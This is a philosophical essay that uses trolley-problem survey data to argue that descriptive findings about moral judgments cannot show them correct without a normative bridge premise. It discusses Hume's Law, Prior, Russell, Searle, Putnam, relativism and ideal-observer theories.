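# Whether Descriptive Evaluation of Moral Judgments Can Assess Correctness Without a Normative Standard

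## What it means to evaluate a moral judgment

A moral judgment is a verdict that an action, a person or an arrangement is right or wrong, permissible or forbidden. Psychologists and anthropologists record which judgments people make and try to explain how they make them. Computer scientists have recently begun to do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Even thorough research of this kind can leave open whether the judgments are correct. Philosophers disagree over whether such findings could ever settle that question, or whether an evaluator must always add a premise about what is right.

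The trolley cases of the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson illustrate the problem. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented versions of two of them to visitors to a website. In one, Denise is a passenger on a train whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people are on the track ahead, and she can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the other, Frank is on a footbridge and can save five people from a runaway train only by shoving a large man into its path. Denise's act was judged morally permissible by 89% of respondents, and Frank's by 11%.

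About nine people in ten accept diverting the train, and about nine in ten reject pushing the man. Hauser and colleagues give each figure a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points, which reflects uncertainty about how many people would say yes. A larger survey would shrink that margin, but it would not show whether either majority is right.

### Facts about judgments and claims about what is right

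Descriptive ethics investigates and explains patterns in moral judgment, as Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues put it in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, and it takes no stance on whether the judgments are true. Normative ethics asks what makes an act right or wrong, and often answers with rules or principles. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. In Frank's footbridge case, a descriptive researcher asks how many people would forbid the shove and why, a normative theorist asks whether Frank may do it, and a metaethicist asks whether any fact makes an answer correct and, if so, what sort of fact it is.

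A descriptive claim is about what is the case, including what people judge to be right and why. A normative claim is about what ought to be done or believed, or about what is good, right or wrong. "Denise may turn the train" is a normative claim. "Most respondents think Denise may turn the train" is a descriptive claim about a moral judgment, and anyone can accept it while thinking that most respondents are mistaken. Philosophers call this difference the fact/value distinction, and the dispute over whether moral conclusions can be derived from facts alone goes back through G. E. Moore to David Hume.

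A person can accept the distinction and still think that science is relevant to ethics. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who has run many of the best-known experiments on trolley cases, calls the distinction sharp and crucial in *From neural 'is' to moral 'ought'* (2003). He also argues there that scientific information can prompt people to re-evaluate their moral values.

Researchers can move from describing moral judgments to evaluating them without saying so. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral reasoning as developing from self-interest in childhood to obedience to social norms and, in some people, to universal principles reached by abstract reasoning. His account of the order in which people's reasoning changes is descriptive, and evidence could confirm or refute it. But Kohlberg also treated the last stage as superior, which the fact that it comes later does not show. Clausen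 and colleagues repeat a long-standing criticism that the theory here drifts from description towards normative evaluation.

Any grading of moral judgments, including Kohlberg's ranking, needs a standard of correctness, which is whatever a judgment must match or satisfy to count as correct. For some questions about the footbridge, nobody disputes the standard. A respondent who says that four people will die unless Frank acts has miscounted, because the story puts five on the track. But there are several possible standards for judging whether Frank may push, and they do not all give the same answer. They include the opinion of the majority, the number of lives saved, a rule against using one person as a means of rescuing others, and the considered view of moral philosophers.

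### Four things an evaluator can report

Someone who studies the footbridge case can report which answer people gave, what produced that answer, whether it matches some reference, and whether it is correct. Published work often fails to distinguish these, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

The simplest kind of description reports people's answers, and in this case the data are unusually complete. In every subgroup that Hauser and colleagues tested, including those defined by nationality, religion, education, age and sex, significantly more people approved of Denise's diverting the train than of Frank's shove. Exposure to moral philosophy made almost no difference. Among respondents who had it, 91% approved of diverting the train and 11% approved of the shove, compared with 89% and 11% of the rest.

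Reporting what produced the answer is harder, because several explanations fit the same figures. Frank uses the man's death as a means, whereas the death on Denise's side track is a side effect. Frank also creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one, and he physically touches his victim. To isolate the first difference, Hauser and colleagues wrote two more cases in which a bystander throws a switch. 56% of respondents thought the act permissible when the man's body would slow the train, compared with 72% when he stood in front of a heavy object that would slow it. The contrast between means and side effect therefore influences people's verdicts to some extent, but its effect is far smaller than the gap between Denise and Frank.

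Whether the agent physically pushes the man also affects people's judgments. *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), circulated as work in progress, describes an experiment that varied how the man leaves the footbridge. When the agent pushed him by hand, 31% of subjects approved, and 33% approved when the agent used a pole. Approval rose to 59% when the agent dropped him through a trapdoor with a switch, and to 63% when the switch was somewhere else. Greene calls this factor personal force. He explains its effect by two competing mental processes, one emotional and one more deliberate, and thinks the emotional one drives the refusal to push.

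Suppose that all of this is right and that later research fills in all the remaining detail. We would then know exactly why most people forbid the shove. They may be responding to Frank's use of a man as a means, to the thought of physical contact, or, given the evidence above, probably to both. None of the experiments measured whether either factor ought to count.

Hauser and colleagues asked people who had approved of Denise's act and condemned Frank's to justify the contrast. After excluding blank replies and replies that added assumptions to the story, they judged 70% of the justifications insufficient. They counted a justification as sufficient if it correctly named any factual difference between the cases and claimed that difference as the basis of the judgment. They chose this lenient criterion to avoid prejudging which differences are morally relevant. The 70% figure therefore measures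 how well people can explain their judgments, and a judgment can be right or wrong however well it is explained.

A report of a match compares the answer with reference answers, which the evaluation treats as its key. The result here depends on the key. The person who forbids the shove scores well by definition if the key is majority opinion. That person also scores well if the key is the principle of double effect, on which it may be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. The same person fails if the key is a simple consequentialist theory, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome, since five deaths are worse than one. Taking the key from experts does not solve this problem. Thomson did as much as anyone to establish the trolley problem, but *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) notes that she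 argued in 2008 that a bystander may not divert the trolley. A key taken from her would count the usual majority answer, that the bystander may divert it, as wrong.

If someone adopts a principle because it fits common verdicts, its fit is no independent evidence that those verdicts are true. This is a problem for the match with double effect, which may look like the most promising of these because the principle supplies a reason along with a verdict. According to Berker, philosophers who work on the trolley problem usually assume that common intuitions about the cases are largely accurate, and they look for a principle that fits. Double effect is older than the trolley cases and has other arguments behind it, so this does not refute the principle. But it would be circular to support the principle with the survey figures and then use the principle to show that the surveyed verdicts are correct.

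Hauser and colleagues did use their own answer key at one point. They excluded respondents who, in either of two control cases, approved of an action that led to a death when an alternative with no downside was available. Only 2.7% failed. The exclusion was meant to catch people who were not taking the test seriously, and it is a reasonable attention check because hardly anyone would contest the expected answer. The footbridge case has no uncontested answer that could serve as a key.

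An evaluator could know the full distribution of answers, what caused them, and which ones match each reference anyone has proposed, and still not know whether the judgment that Frank may push the man is correct. The word "correct" can obscure this gap. Hauser and colleagues consider whether respondents with more time might have found the "correct answer" when they explained themselves, by which they mean the principle that accounts for the respondents' own pattern of verdicts. Respondents who found that principle would understand their own verdicts better, but the verdicts could still be mistaken.

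### The argument from standards

The reasoning behind this gap fits into four steps:

1. To call a judgment correct is to say that it meets a standard of correctness.
2. The choice of that standard is a normative matter.
3. Descriptive findings alone do not settle normative matters.
4. So descriptive findings alone do not establish that a judgment is correct.

Premise 1 requires very little. It leaves open whether the standard holds for everyone or only within a culture, and whether people discover it or make it. Once someone has fixed a standard, it can also be a matter of fact whether a judgment meets it, just as it is a matter of fact that most respondents disagree with the simple consequentialist about Frank.

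The argument depends more on premise 2. An evaluator who tries to avoid it by counting opinions instead of choosing a standard must still choose which majority to follow. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 participants responded to the same kind of cases. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley and 51% chose to push the man. People in every country were more willing to divert than to push, as in the earlier survey, but the earlier survey's large majority against pushing did not appear.

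The two studies are not strictly comparable. Awad and colleagues asked what the man in the picture should do, while Hauser and colleagues had asked what was permissible. Awad and colleagues also recruited volunteers on a popular website, and estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men. The make-up of the sample might explain the rise, but the wording probably does not, since a person who thinks the man should push presumably also thinks that he may. Such explanations make it harder for an evaluator to use the majority as a standard. The evaluator would have to decide whether to count the visitors to one website or the other, or to weight them until they resemble some population. That is a decision about whose opinion should matter, and neither data set can settle it.

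A critic could reject premise 2 by holding that moral correctness is a fact of some kind, so people can discover the standard through inquiry and do not have to choose it. Another could reject premise 3 by giving a valid argument from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion.

The conclusion applies to error as well as correctness, because calling a judgment mistaken means saying that it fails the standard. It does not imply that moral questions have no right answers. A person can accept all four steps and still be certain that Frank must not push. They need only deny that their certainty rests on survey data.

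### A whole theory or a single premise

By this argument, grading a moral judgment requires some normative premise, but the premise can be small. It doesn't require first settling which moral theory is true, which is unlikely to happen soon given how long the theories have been in dispute.

Greene gives the example of research supporting the descriptive claim that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. This claim alone implies nothing about fairness, but together with the premise that juries in capital cases ought to regard race as irrelevant, it implies that at least some of their decisions are unfair. The added premise is a bridge principle, which links facts of some kind to a normative conclusion. It does not come from the research, but it is far from a moral theory. Consequentialists and their opponents can accept it for different reasons, and so can people who have never heard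 of consequentialism.

Greene wrote this in answer to Berker, who had argued that attempts to draw normative conclusions from neuroscience either rest on a bad inference or appeal to substantive moral intuitions that make the neuroscience irrelevant. Greene concedes that a moral premise is needed but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. He is clearly right about the jury case, because the principle that race is irrelevant cannot show that any actual jury has done wrong without evidence of how juries behave. But Berker was writing about brain data in particular, and Greene allows that his moral argument could do without them if other evidence supported his account of the psychology. The two agree that the facts do not yield the verdict by themselves, which is the point that matters for the four-step argument.

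The footbridge case follows the same pattern. Greene's descriptive premise is that personal force strongly influences people's verdicts on trolley cases. His bridge principle is that personal force makes no difference to whether such acts are acceptable, and he thinks nearly everyone believes this. He concludes that a morally irrelevant factor influences these verdicts, which makes them at least somewhat unreliable. Even a bridge principle this small can be disputed. In a passage that Greene quotes, Berker had doubted moves of this kind because once researchers have identified the features people are responding to, it may no longer seem obvious that those features are irrelevant.

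Greene's premise that personal force does not matter morally supports only the limited conclusion that a verdict is somewhat unreliable, not that it is false. Someone who accepts the premise can still forbid the shove because Frank would be using the man as a means, a difference to which, as Greene acknowledges, people's judgments also respond. To conclude that Frank may push, an evaluator would have to add that using a person as a means does not matter either, or that saving five lives outweighs it. Those claims lack the agreement that made the first premise so useful.

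## Whether a moral verdict can follow from facts alone

One valid argument from purely descriptive premises to a verdict on Frank's shove would refute the claim that descriptive findings alone do not settle normative matters. Philosophers have proposed several arguments of this general kind, and some are valid. Whether they help an evaluator depends on exactly what the rule against such arguments forbids.

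### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 3, part 1, section 1), David Hume observes that writers on morality start with claims about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to claims that all use "ought" or "ought not". Hume thinks these writers should explain the switch, because it "seems altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce "ought" claims from "is" claims, which express a quite different kind of relation.

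Hume's Law is the modern name for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives a theological example. "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X". Adding "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X" makes the argument valid, but this is a moral principle, and someone could believe that God commands X while rejecting the principle. Pigden reads Hume as making a point about logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. On this reading, the point does not depend on Hume's view that morality rests on sentiment. Ralph Cudworth, who thought that reason discovers moral truths, had made the same point earlier.

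G. E. Moore's open-question argument, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), is meant to establish what properties there are, whereas Hume's Law is about which sentences follow from which. Suppose "good" is defined as "pleasant". A person who knows that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two words had the same meaning, that would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. Moore thought that every definition in natural terms would leave such a question open, and he concluded that goodness is a simple property, distinct from pleasure and from every other natural property.

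The standard reply to Moore is that two concepts can refer to the same property. Someone can understand both "water" and "H2O" and still wonder whether water is H2O, which chemists had to discover. Moore's open question shows at most that "good" and "pleasant" express different concepts, so it does not refute naturalist theories, which hold that goodness is a natural property.

But a naturalist theory would not close Hume's gap either. Suppose that goodness and pleasure are the same property. An evaluator still needs that identity as a premise to infer "this is good" from "this is pleasant", and Pigden counts such an identity as a moral claim. The evaluator would therefore have a standard of correctness, though perhaps a discovered one.

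### Prior's counterexample

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a 1949 book and attacked it in a 1960 paper. Let F be a factual sentence, such as "Tea-drinking is common in England", and let N be a moral one, such as "All New Zealanders ought to be shot". The question is whether the sentence "F or N" is moral.

- If "F or N" is moral, then a moral sentence follows from F alone, since "F or N" is true whenever F is.
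- If "F or N" is not moral, then N follows from two premises that are not moral, "F or N" and "not F".

Either way, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. Prior gets this result using only the ordinary logic of "or" and "not", without special assumptions about "ought".

The result is useless to an evaluator. From the finding that 89% of respondents approved of Denise's act, we can validly derive both "Either 89% approved of Denise's act or Frank may not push" and "Either 89% approved of Denise's act or Frank must push". Both are true because the survey figure is true, and we learn nothing about Frank from either. We could infer a verdict on Frank only if we learned that the survey figure was false, but then we would lose our only reason for believing either sentence.

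In repairing Hume's Law, Pigden explains the problem with the step from F to "F or N". We can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument remains valid. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in a conclusion when any other expression of the same grammatical type could replace it without making the argument invalid. He proves that a term missing from the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument. Premises place no constraint on a term they do not contain, so if some replacement could make the conclusion false while the premises stayed true, we could reinterpret the original term to mean the same as the replacement. The original argument would then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it would not be valid.

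When N follows from "F or N" and "not F", by contrast, the moral term is not vacuous, but it already appears in the premises. Hume's Law becomes a special case of a rule that isn't specific to ethics, since conclusions about hedgehogs also need premises about hedgehogs. This repair works only if "ought" is an ordinary term rather than a logical one like "not" or "all". Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, usually treats "ought" as a logical operator, so Pigden has to deny that it is genuine logic.

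Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* avoids that denial, and her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) develops the approach at length. Her formal models contain a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, some of which count as "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world, and "it is permissible that p" is true when p holds in at least one. Changing which worlds count as superb, while keeping everything else fixed, amounts to changing the moral standard. A sentence is normative if some such change could turn it from true to false, and descriptive if none could.

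Russell proves that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees the conclusion under every choice of superb worlds. Without that guarantee, there is a model in which the premises are true and changing which worlds are superb makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are descriptive, they stay true through the change, so the premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

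Russell's account deals with both halves of Prior's argument. "F or N" counts as normative because its truth depends on N whenever F is false. It follows from F, but Russell's exception allows this because no change of standard can make "F or N" false once F is true. The premises "F or N" and "not F" are together already normative, so deriving N from them doesn't break Hume's Law.

The exception also covers arguments from inability. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, then "Frank cannot save all six people" entails "It is not the case that Frank ought to save all six". Russell accepts arguments of this form in her logic. They fall under the exception because no possible world in which Frank saves everyone is available to count as superb. An evaluator could therefore use facts about ability to show that a judgment of obligation was mistaken. So the claim that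 descriptive findings alone never settle normative matters needs a qualification, but only for cases in which every standard gives the same answer. The dispute about Frank is not such a case, because he can either push or refrain, and different standards permit different actions.

Pigden would resist even this concession. He points out that Martin Luther's theology implies obligations that people cannot fulfil, and he thinks it absurd to call that view self-contradictory. If he is right, "ought implies can" is a substantive principle about morality, and an evaluator who relies on it has added a normative premise.

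Neither repair shows that moral claims merely express feelings or lack truth values. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, notes that Russell's method also proves, with similar qualifications, that claims about the future do not follow from claims about the past. Nobody concludes from this that there are no truths about the future. Similarly, moral facts may exist even though we cannot deduce them from non-moral facts.

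### Searle's promise

John Searle's proposed counterexample looks more useful than Prior's, because it ends by telling someone to pay a debt. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, moves from words to duty as follows:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
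4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises and maintains that none of them is evaluative. To get from the words to the promise, he uses a fact about English usage and the assumption that the circumstances were normal, for example that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. Promising then creates an obligation by definition. The remaining steps rest on the tautologies that people who have placed themselves under an obligation are under one, and that people ought to do what they are obligated to do, other things being equal.

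Searle argues that the condition "other things being equal" need not conceal an evaluation, because it can hold simply when nobody has a reason to offer against payment. If critics still object, he is willing to move the phrase into the conclusion, which would then be that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal. But he grants that once someone does offer a contrary reason, the situation typically calls for an evaluation. This would limit the argument's use in the footbridge case even if it were sound. If Frank had promised to protect the five people on the track, Searle's reasoning would establish that he ought to protect them, other things being equal, but they are not equal because he would have to kill a man to do it.

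The main dispute concerns the move from Jones's words to his promise. Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, distinguishes a detached report of how a group uses a word from a participant's unreserved use of it. An observer who rejects the institution of promising can still report that Jones did what English speakers call promising. That report follows from the facts about Jones's words and their circumstances, but the observer can conclude from it only that Jones ought to pay according to those speakers. To say without reservation that Jones promised is to accept that such acts bind people, and on Flew's view this acceptance supplies the norm. He compares "infidel" and "kulak", which people also apply on factual grounds, but which we can refuse to use even when we agree that the grounds are present.

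Searle had anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that he was using the words in his argument literally, and that it was irrelevant whether someone could construct a parallel argument in reported speech. He also held that "One ought to keep one's promises" is a tautology, like "Triangles have three sides". He thought that people who doubt this are confusing it with the separate question of whether we ought to have an institution of promising at all.

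Flew has the stronger argument in this exchange, as the example of duelling shows. A code of honour might define a "challenge" as obliging the man who receives it to fight a duel. If someone then utters the required words in the required circumstances, an argument with the same structure as Searle's leads to the conclusion that the other man ought to fight. Most people would reject this conclusion. They would agree that he had received what duellists call a challenge but deny that this gave him any reason to fight. Searle's own example is more convincing because nearly everyone already accepts that promises are binding.

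### Words that describe and evaluate

"Cruel", "brave" and "rude" raise a similar problem outside formal institutions. Philosophers call these thick concepts because they seem to both describe and evaluate an act. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it hardly describes the act.

Hilary Putnam made "cruel" his main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions is describing the king and explaining the rebellions. Putnam thought the word had the same meaning in both uses. He accepted that we can sometimes usefully distinguish facts from values, but denied that every claim can be classed as only one or the other.

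A defender of a strict division between facts and values can try to split "cruel" into a description, "causes great suffering", and a condemnation. Putnam replied that the description does not fit the way people use the word. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone can also be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by deliberately leading a gifted young person into a life that wastes the gift. To apply "cruel" correctly to new cases, a speaker has to understand what people who use the word care about.

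An evaluator who observes that Frank's shove was cruel and concludes that it was wrong relies on a normative standard, whether or not Putnam is right that "cruel" cannot be split into description and evaluation. If he is right, nobody can apply the word without drawing on an evaluative outlook, so the observation already depends on a standard and is not purely descriptive. If he is wrong, the descriptive part of the word leaves the verdict open, and the condemnation is the missing normative premise. The entanglement of fact and value therefore makes the standard harder to see but does not remove the need for it. Even if everyone agreed that the shove was cruel, that would not settle whether Frank may push, because some people think cruel acts are permissible when enough lives depend on them.

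Putnam's argument does raise a problem for research that claims to be purely descriptive. If a story says that a character "abuses" his authority, its writer has evaluated him before any respondent answers. A researcher who sorts answers by whether they mention "cruelty" also makes an evaluation if the researcher decides what counts as cruel. Hauser and colleagues reduced this risk with their lenient criterion for a sufficient justification. Putnam also argued that scientists rely on values such as coherence and simplicity when they choose between theories. That seems correct, but these values are standards for judging theories, and they do not determine whether Frank may push.

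### How people infer "ought" from "is"

People readily infer norms from descriptions, whether or not the inference is logically valid. A trolley story contains no "ought", yet its readers still reach a verdict. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) proposed an account of this inference in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*. In their account, a reader judges that saving five people is good and that turning the trolley would save them. The reader then transfers the value of the outcome to the act, and finally turns that value into a "should" or a "may", a step the researchers call deontic bridging.

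Online participants read three dilemmas designed to test the account. In one, an anthropologist named Ben works with a religious sect whose beliefs restrict fruit and vegetables so severely that many members have scurvy. If he gets them to eat more of these foods, he will save them from vitamin C deficiency but offend their beliefs. Participants rated on seven-point scales how strongly conclusions such as "Ben should get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables" followed from the story, and how morally right that action was. They gave the same two ratings for respecting the sect's beliefs. Some participants also received information designed to block one of the steps in the inference.

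The first experiment analysed responses from 95 people. Those who learned that the sect members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables gave lower ratings both to the conclusion that Ben should change the diet and to the rightness of doing so. Their ratings for respecting the beliefs did not differ significantly from those of other participants.

The second experiment, with 188 people, weakened the link between the action and the cure. Ratings for changing the diet fell when participants learned that another food in it prevented the body from absorbing vitamin C. The effect was weaker, and only borderline, when they learned that beef liver would work as well.

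In both experiments, participants who read that a professional code required Ben to respect the beliefs also gave lower ratings for changing the diet. In the second experiment, contrary to prediction, this information led participants to rate respecting the beliefs as more right. Elqayam and colleagues conclude that inferring "ought" from "is" is linked to judging acts by their consequences and largely not to judging them by existing duties. The evidence for the claim about duties is weaker, because each condition had only 18 to 34 people and the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

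Elqayam and Jonathan Evans, another member of the team, have elsewhere objected to psychologists who use data to decide how people ought to reason. In this study the team explicitly set aside whether the inference from "is" to "ought" is valid. They were right to do so, because validity depends on whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false, and the number of people who draw an inference has no bearing on that. The same article describes a well-known reasoning task that illustrates this. Four cards show A, F, 6 and 4, and participants must turn over only those that would test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 6 on the other". They need to turn over the A and the 4, since an A on the back of the 4 would break the rule. Typically about 10% choose that pair, so most participants do not test the rule properly.

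The findings count against treating the participants' inference as a valid deduction. Adding premises cannot make a valid argument invalid, but learning of the allergy made participants less willing to accept that Ben should change the diet. Their inference was a reasonable provisional conclusion from what they knew. It also relied on a value as well as facts. The researchers say that the reader begins by taking the outcome to be good, and they describe the premises as "descriptive (although value-laden)". If we state that value explicitly, the argument has a normative premise.

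### A bridge principle on the footbridge

We can do the same for Frank's case by writing out each argument in full. An argument for pushing could run:

- **Fact:** Pushing the man would kill him and save five people, and Frank has no other way to save them.
- **Bridge principle:** When an agent cannot save everyone, the agent may do whatever leaves the fewest people dead.
- **Verdict:** Frank may push.

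An argument against pushing could run:

- **Fact:** Frank would be using the man's death as a means of saving five people.
- **Bridge principle:** Nobody may use one person's death as a means of saving others.
- **Verdict:** Frank may not push.

Both factual premises are true of the story, and people on either side of the dispute can accept them. Neither verdict follows without the bridge principles. Even a premise about this one case, such as "If Frank would be using the man's death as a means, he may not push", is normative by Russell's test, because it could become false if the moral standard changed and the fact stayed the same.

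A bridge principle is easier to overlook when the fact comes from a survey. An evaluator might report that only 11% of respondents thought the shove permissible and conclude that it is wrong. That conclusion requires something like "Whatever a large majority judges impermissible is impermissible". Few people would accept this principle once they saw it written down, because it implies that interracial marriage was wrong wherever a large majority condemned it. Restricting the principle to well-informed majorities would make it more plausible, but the evaluator would have to defend it with reasons other than the 11% figure.

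## Theories on which moral correctness is itself a matter of fact

Several metaethical theories identify moral correctness with a fact, such as what a community has implicitly agreed to or how a fully informed observer would react. If one of them is true, an evaluator can discover the standard for judging Frank's shove rather than having to choose one, and the second premise of the argument from standards looks false.

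To see how much such a theory would help, suppose researchers had complete data on the footbridge case: who rejects the push, which features of the story each person responded to, and how they came to respond that way. What else would an evaluator need to tell whether the people who reject the push are right?

### Relativism and the norms of a group

In *Moral Relativism Defended*, Harman (1975) argues that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. He holds that an important class of moral judgments make sense only in relation to such an agreement. On this view, "Frank ought not to push" is correct if the agreement that applies to Frank forbids pushing. The agreement consists in people's intentions and their expectations of one another, so it need not be written down.

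Harman used this theory to explain a pattern similar to the footbridge verdicts. Most people think a doctor may not cut up one patient to save five others who need organs, although they also think doctors should help as many patients as they can. Harman suggested that the implicit agreement is a compromise between people of unequal wealth and power. Everyone gains from a strong rule against harming, but the rich and powerful would lose from an equally strong rule requiring help. If he is right about both the theory and the history, the same agreement explains why people condemn the doctor and makes their verdict correct.

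An evaluator would have to find out which agreement applies to Frank, who may belong to a nation, a church and a profession whose members disagree about the push. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, Harman holds that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it or rejects it only out of ignorance. So Frank's own commitments matter, and a survey of strangers is evidence of those commitments only to the extent that he resembles the strangers. If he rejected the rule against using people, and not out of ignorance, the rule would not apply to him, however many respondents condemned the push.

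Relativism can also concern the person who makes the judgment. A handout on Harman's work in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* distinguishes normative moral relativism, the view that different agents can be subject to different ultimate requirements, from moral judgment relativism, the view that every moral judgment refers implicitly to some person, group or set of standards. If moral judgment relativism is true, one respondent can correctly call the push wrong by her standards while another correctly calls it permissible by his. An evaluator could report both results, but to give a single grade, the evaluator would have to choose whose standards to use, and even complete data on both respondents would not determine that choice.

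A survey can't settle what a group's norms imply, because the group can be mistaken about them. Suppose that a group's agreement forbids using one person's death as a means of saving others. In Hauser and colleagues' case about a bystander at a switch, 56% of respondents approved of sending the train into a man whose body would slow it. If those respondents shared the agreement, most of them misapplied it, much as a club can break its own rules for years because nobody has considered two of them together.

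The same 56% is also evidence that the agreement contains no such rule, or has an exception for switches. To decide between these explanations, an evaluator would need more descriptive evidence, such as whether members withdraw their approval once someone points out the conflict. Researchers who accept relativism can therefore discover that a majority is mistaken. But relativism offers no standard by which a coherent agreement could itself be wrong. If a group coherently agreed to permit slavery, the judgment that its members may keep slaves would be correct relative to that agreement, and many philosophers consider this enough reason to reject the theory.

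### Ideal observers and ideal conditions

Ideal-observer theories make correctness depend on reactions that perhaps nobody has ever had. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Roderick Firth's 1952 formula, on which a moral claim about an act means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine what everyone involved experiences, and is impartial. "Pushing is wrong" is correct if every such observer would disapprove of pushing. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on these theories an act is wrong because the observer would disapprove of it, so the observer does not detect a wrongness that was already there.

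Footbridge surveys partly meet this standard. The story states the relevant facts, and respondents do not know Frank or any of the six people at risk. But they may imagine the death of the man on the bridge more vividly than the other five deaths, because the story presents him as an individual whom Frank has to shove and the others only as "five people". Researchers could describe each of the five as fully as the man and see whether approval of the push rises. On Firth's theory, the result would bear on whether the push is wrong, although even careful readers would only approximate the ideal observer.

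Kawall argues that we can often predict the ideal observer's reactions without being omniscient, just as we can predict a bat's reactions without echolocating ourselves. He suggests looking to well-informed people of good character, such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for homeless people in New York during the Depression. This is convincing for torture, which such people condemn, but much less so for the footbridge case, on which thoughtful and well-informed people disagree. If ideal observers would disagree too, Firth's formula implies that the push is neither right nor wrong, because either verdict requires them all to react alike.

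David Lewis proposed a related theory in 1989, on which values are the things that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions (Lewis 1999, *Dispositional theories of value*). He says that this reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Survey answers could still be wrong on this theory, because people may value something only because they imagine it badly. But an evaluator who knew how everyone would respond under ideal conditions would know what is valuable.

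Even then, the evaluator would need more to reach a verdict on Frank. Lewis analyses value in general, and Michael Smith points out in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) that a theory of rightness would need other premises too. Lewis also asks who "we" are in his definition. The answer matters if people would still differ under ideal conditions, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the problem of nonconvergence. Some of us might value saving the five above all and others might value leaving the man alone, however well we all imagined the deaths. If "we" meant people like the speaker, both groups' judgments would be true, but relativism would return. According to *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism* (1984), Harman counted as a relativist anyone who takes "wrong" to refer to what the speaker would feel obliged not to do if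 informed, impartial and otherwise normal.

### Whether the ideal conditions are themselves normative

An ideal-observer theorist has to say which conditions are ideal. Defining them as the conditions under which people get moral questions right would be circular, as Ben-Moshe notes. If the theorist chooses full information and impartiality because they seem to be the proper conditions for judging, the theorist has made a normative choice before anyone looks at the data.

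David Enoch developed a version of this objection in his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, using the example of a watch. We charge a watch's batteries because a working watch better tracks the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could not make the reading wrong. Likewise, if our responses create moral facts, we need some reason to prefer informed responses to our actual ones. The natural reason is that informed people are better at finding the truth, but this assumes that the truth does not depend on their responses.

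Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers Enoch with the example of a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, experimenters may have her cleanse her palate between samples so that she reacts to the flavour itself and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. They need no prior view about which flavour she ought to like. Sobel argues that full information similarly gives a person an accurate idea of what each option would be like, and that a desire based on a false idea is in a sense not a desire for the option.

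This is a good defence of "fully informed", but it does not show that anyone could be fully informed, and Sobel mentions his own earlier doubt about that. A person who had experienced many first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. This doubt concerns whether the condition can be met, and does not make the condition normative.

Sobel's defence does not extend to impartiality. He presents it for theories of well-being, on which a person's good depends on what that person would want, and people can find out which ice cream they like without being impartial. Frank could know everything about all six people and still care most about his brother on the track. His preference would not rest on a mistake about what the deaths would be like, so the theorist needs another reason to disregard it.

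"Impartial" also has more than one meaning, and the difference affects the footbridge verdict. An observer might combine everyone's desires into one system and approve of whatever satisfies it best. That observer would probably approve of the push, since five people want to live and only one has to die. Ben-Moshe denies that Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an eighteenth-century forerunner of Firth's observer, works this way. On his reading, the spectator compares people's interests in the context of each person's own perspective, without merging them into one person. Such a spectator might reject the push. Both observers are impartial in that neither favours anyone because of who they are, so an evaluator who chooses between them has largely decided whether Frank may push.

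Deciding whose interests count raises a similar problem. Ben-Moshe considers a society in which "all concerned" covers slaveholders but not slaves. He replies that a universal spectator represents no particular society and so must consider every person the act affects. This rules out slavery, but it still limits the spectator's concern to persons. Deciding whether the spectator should also consider animals requires a view about which beings matter morally.

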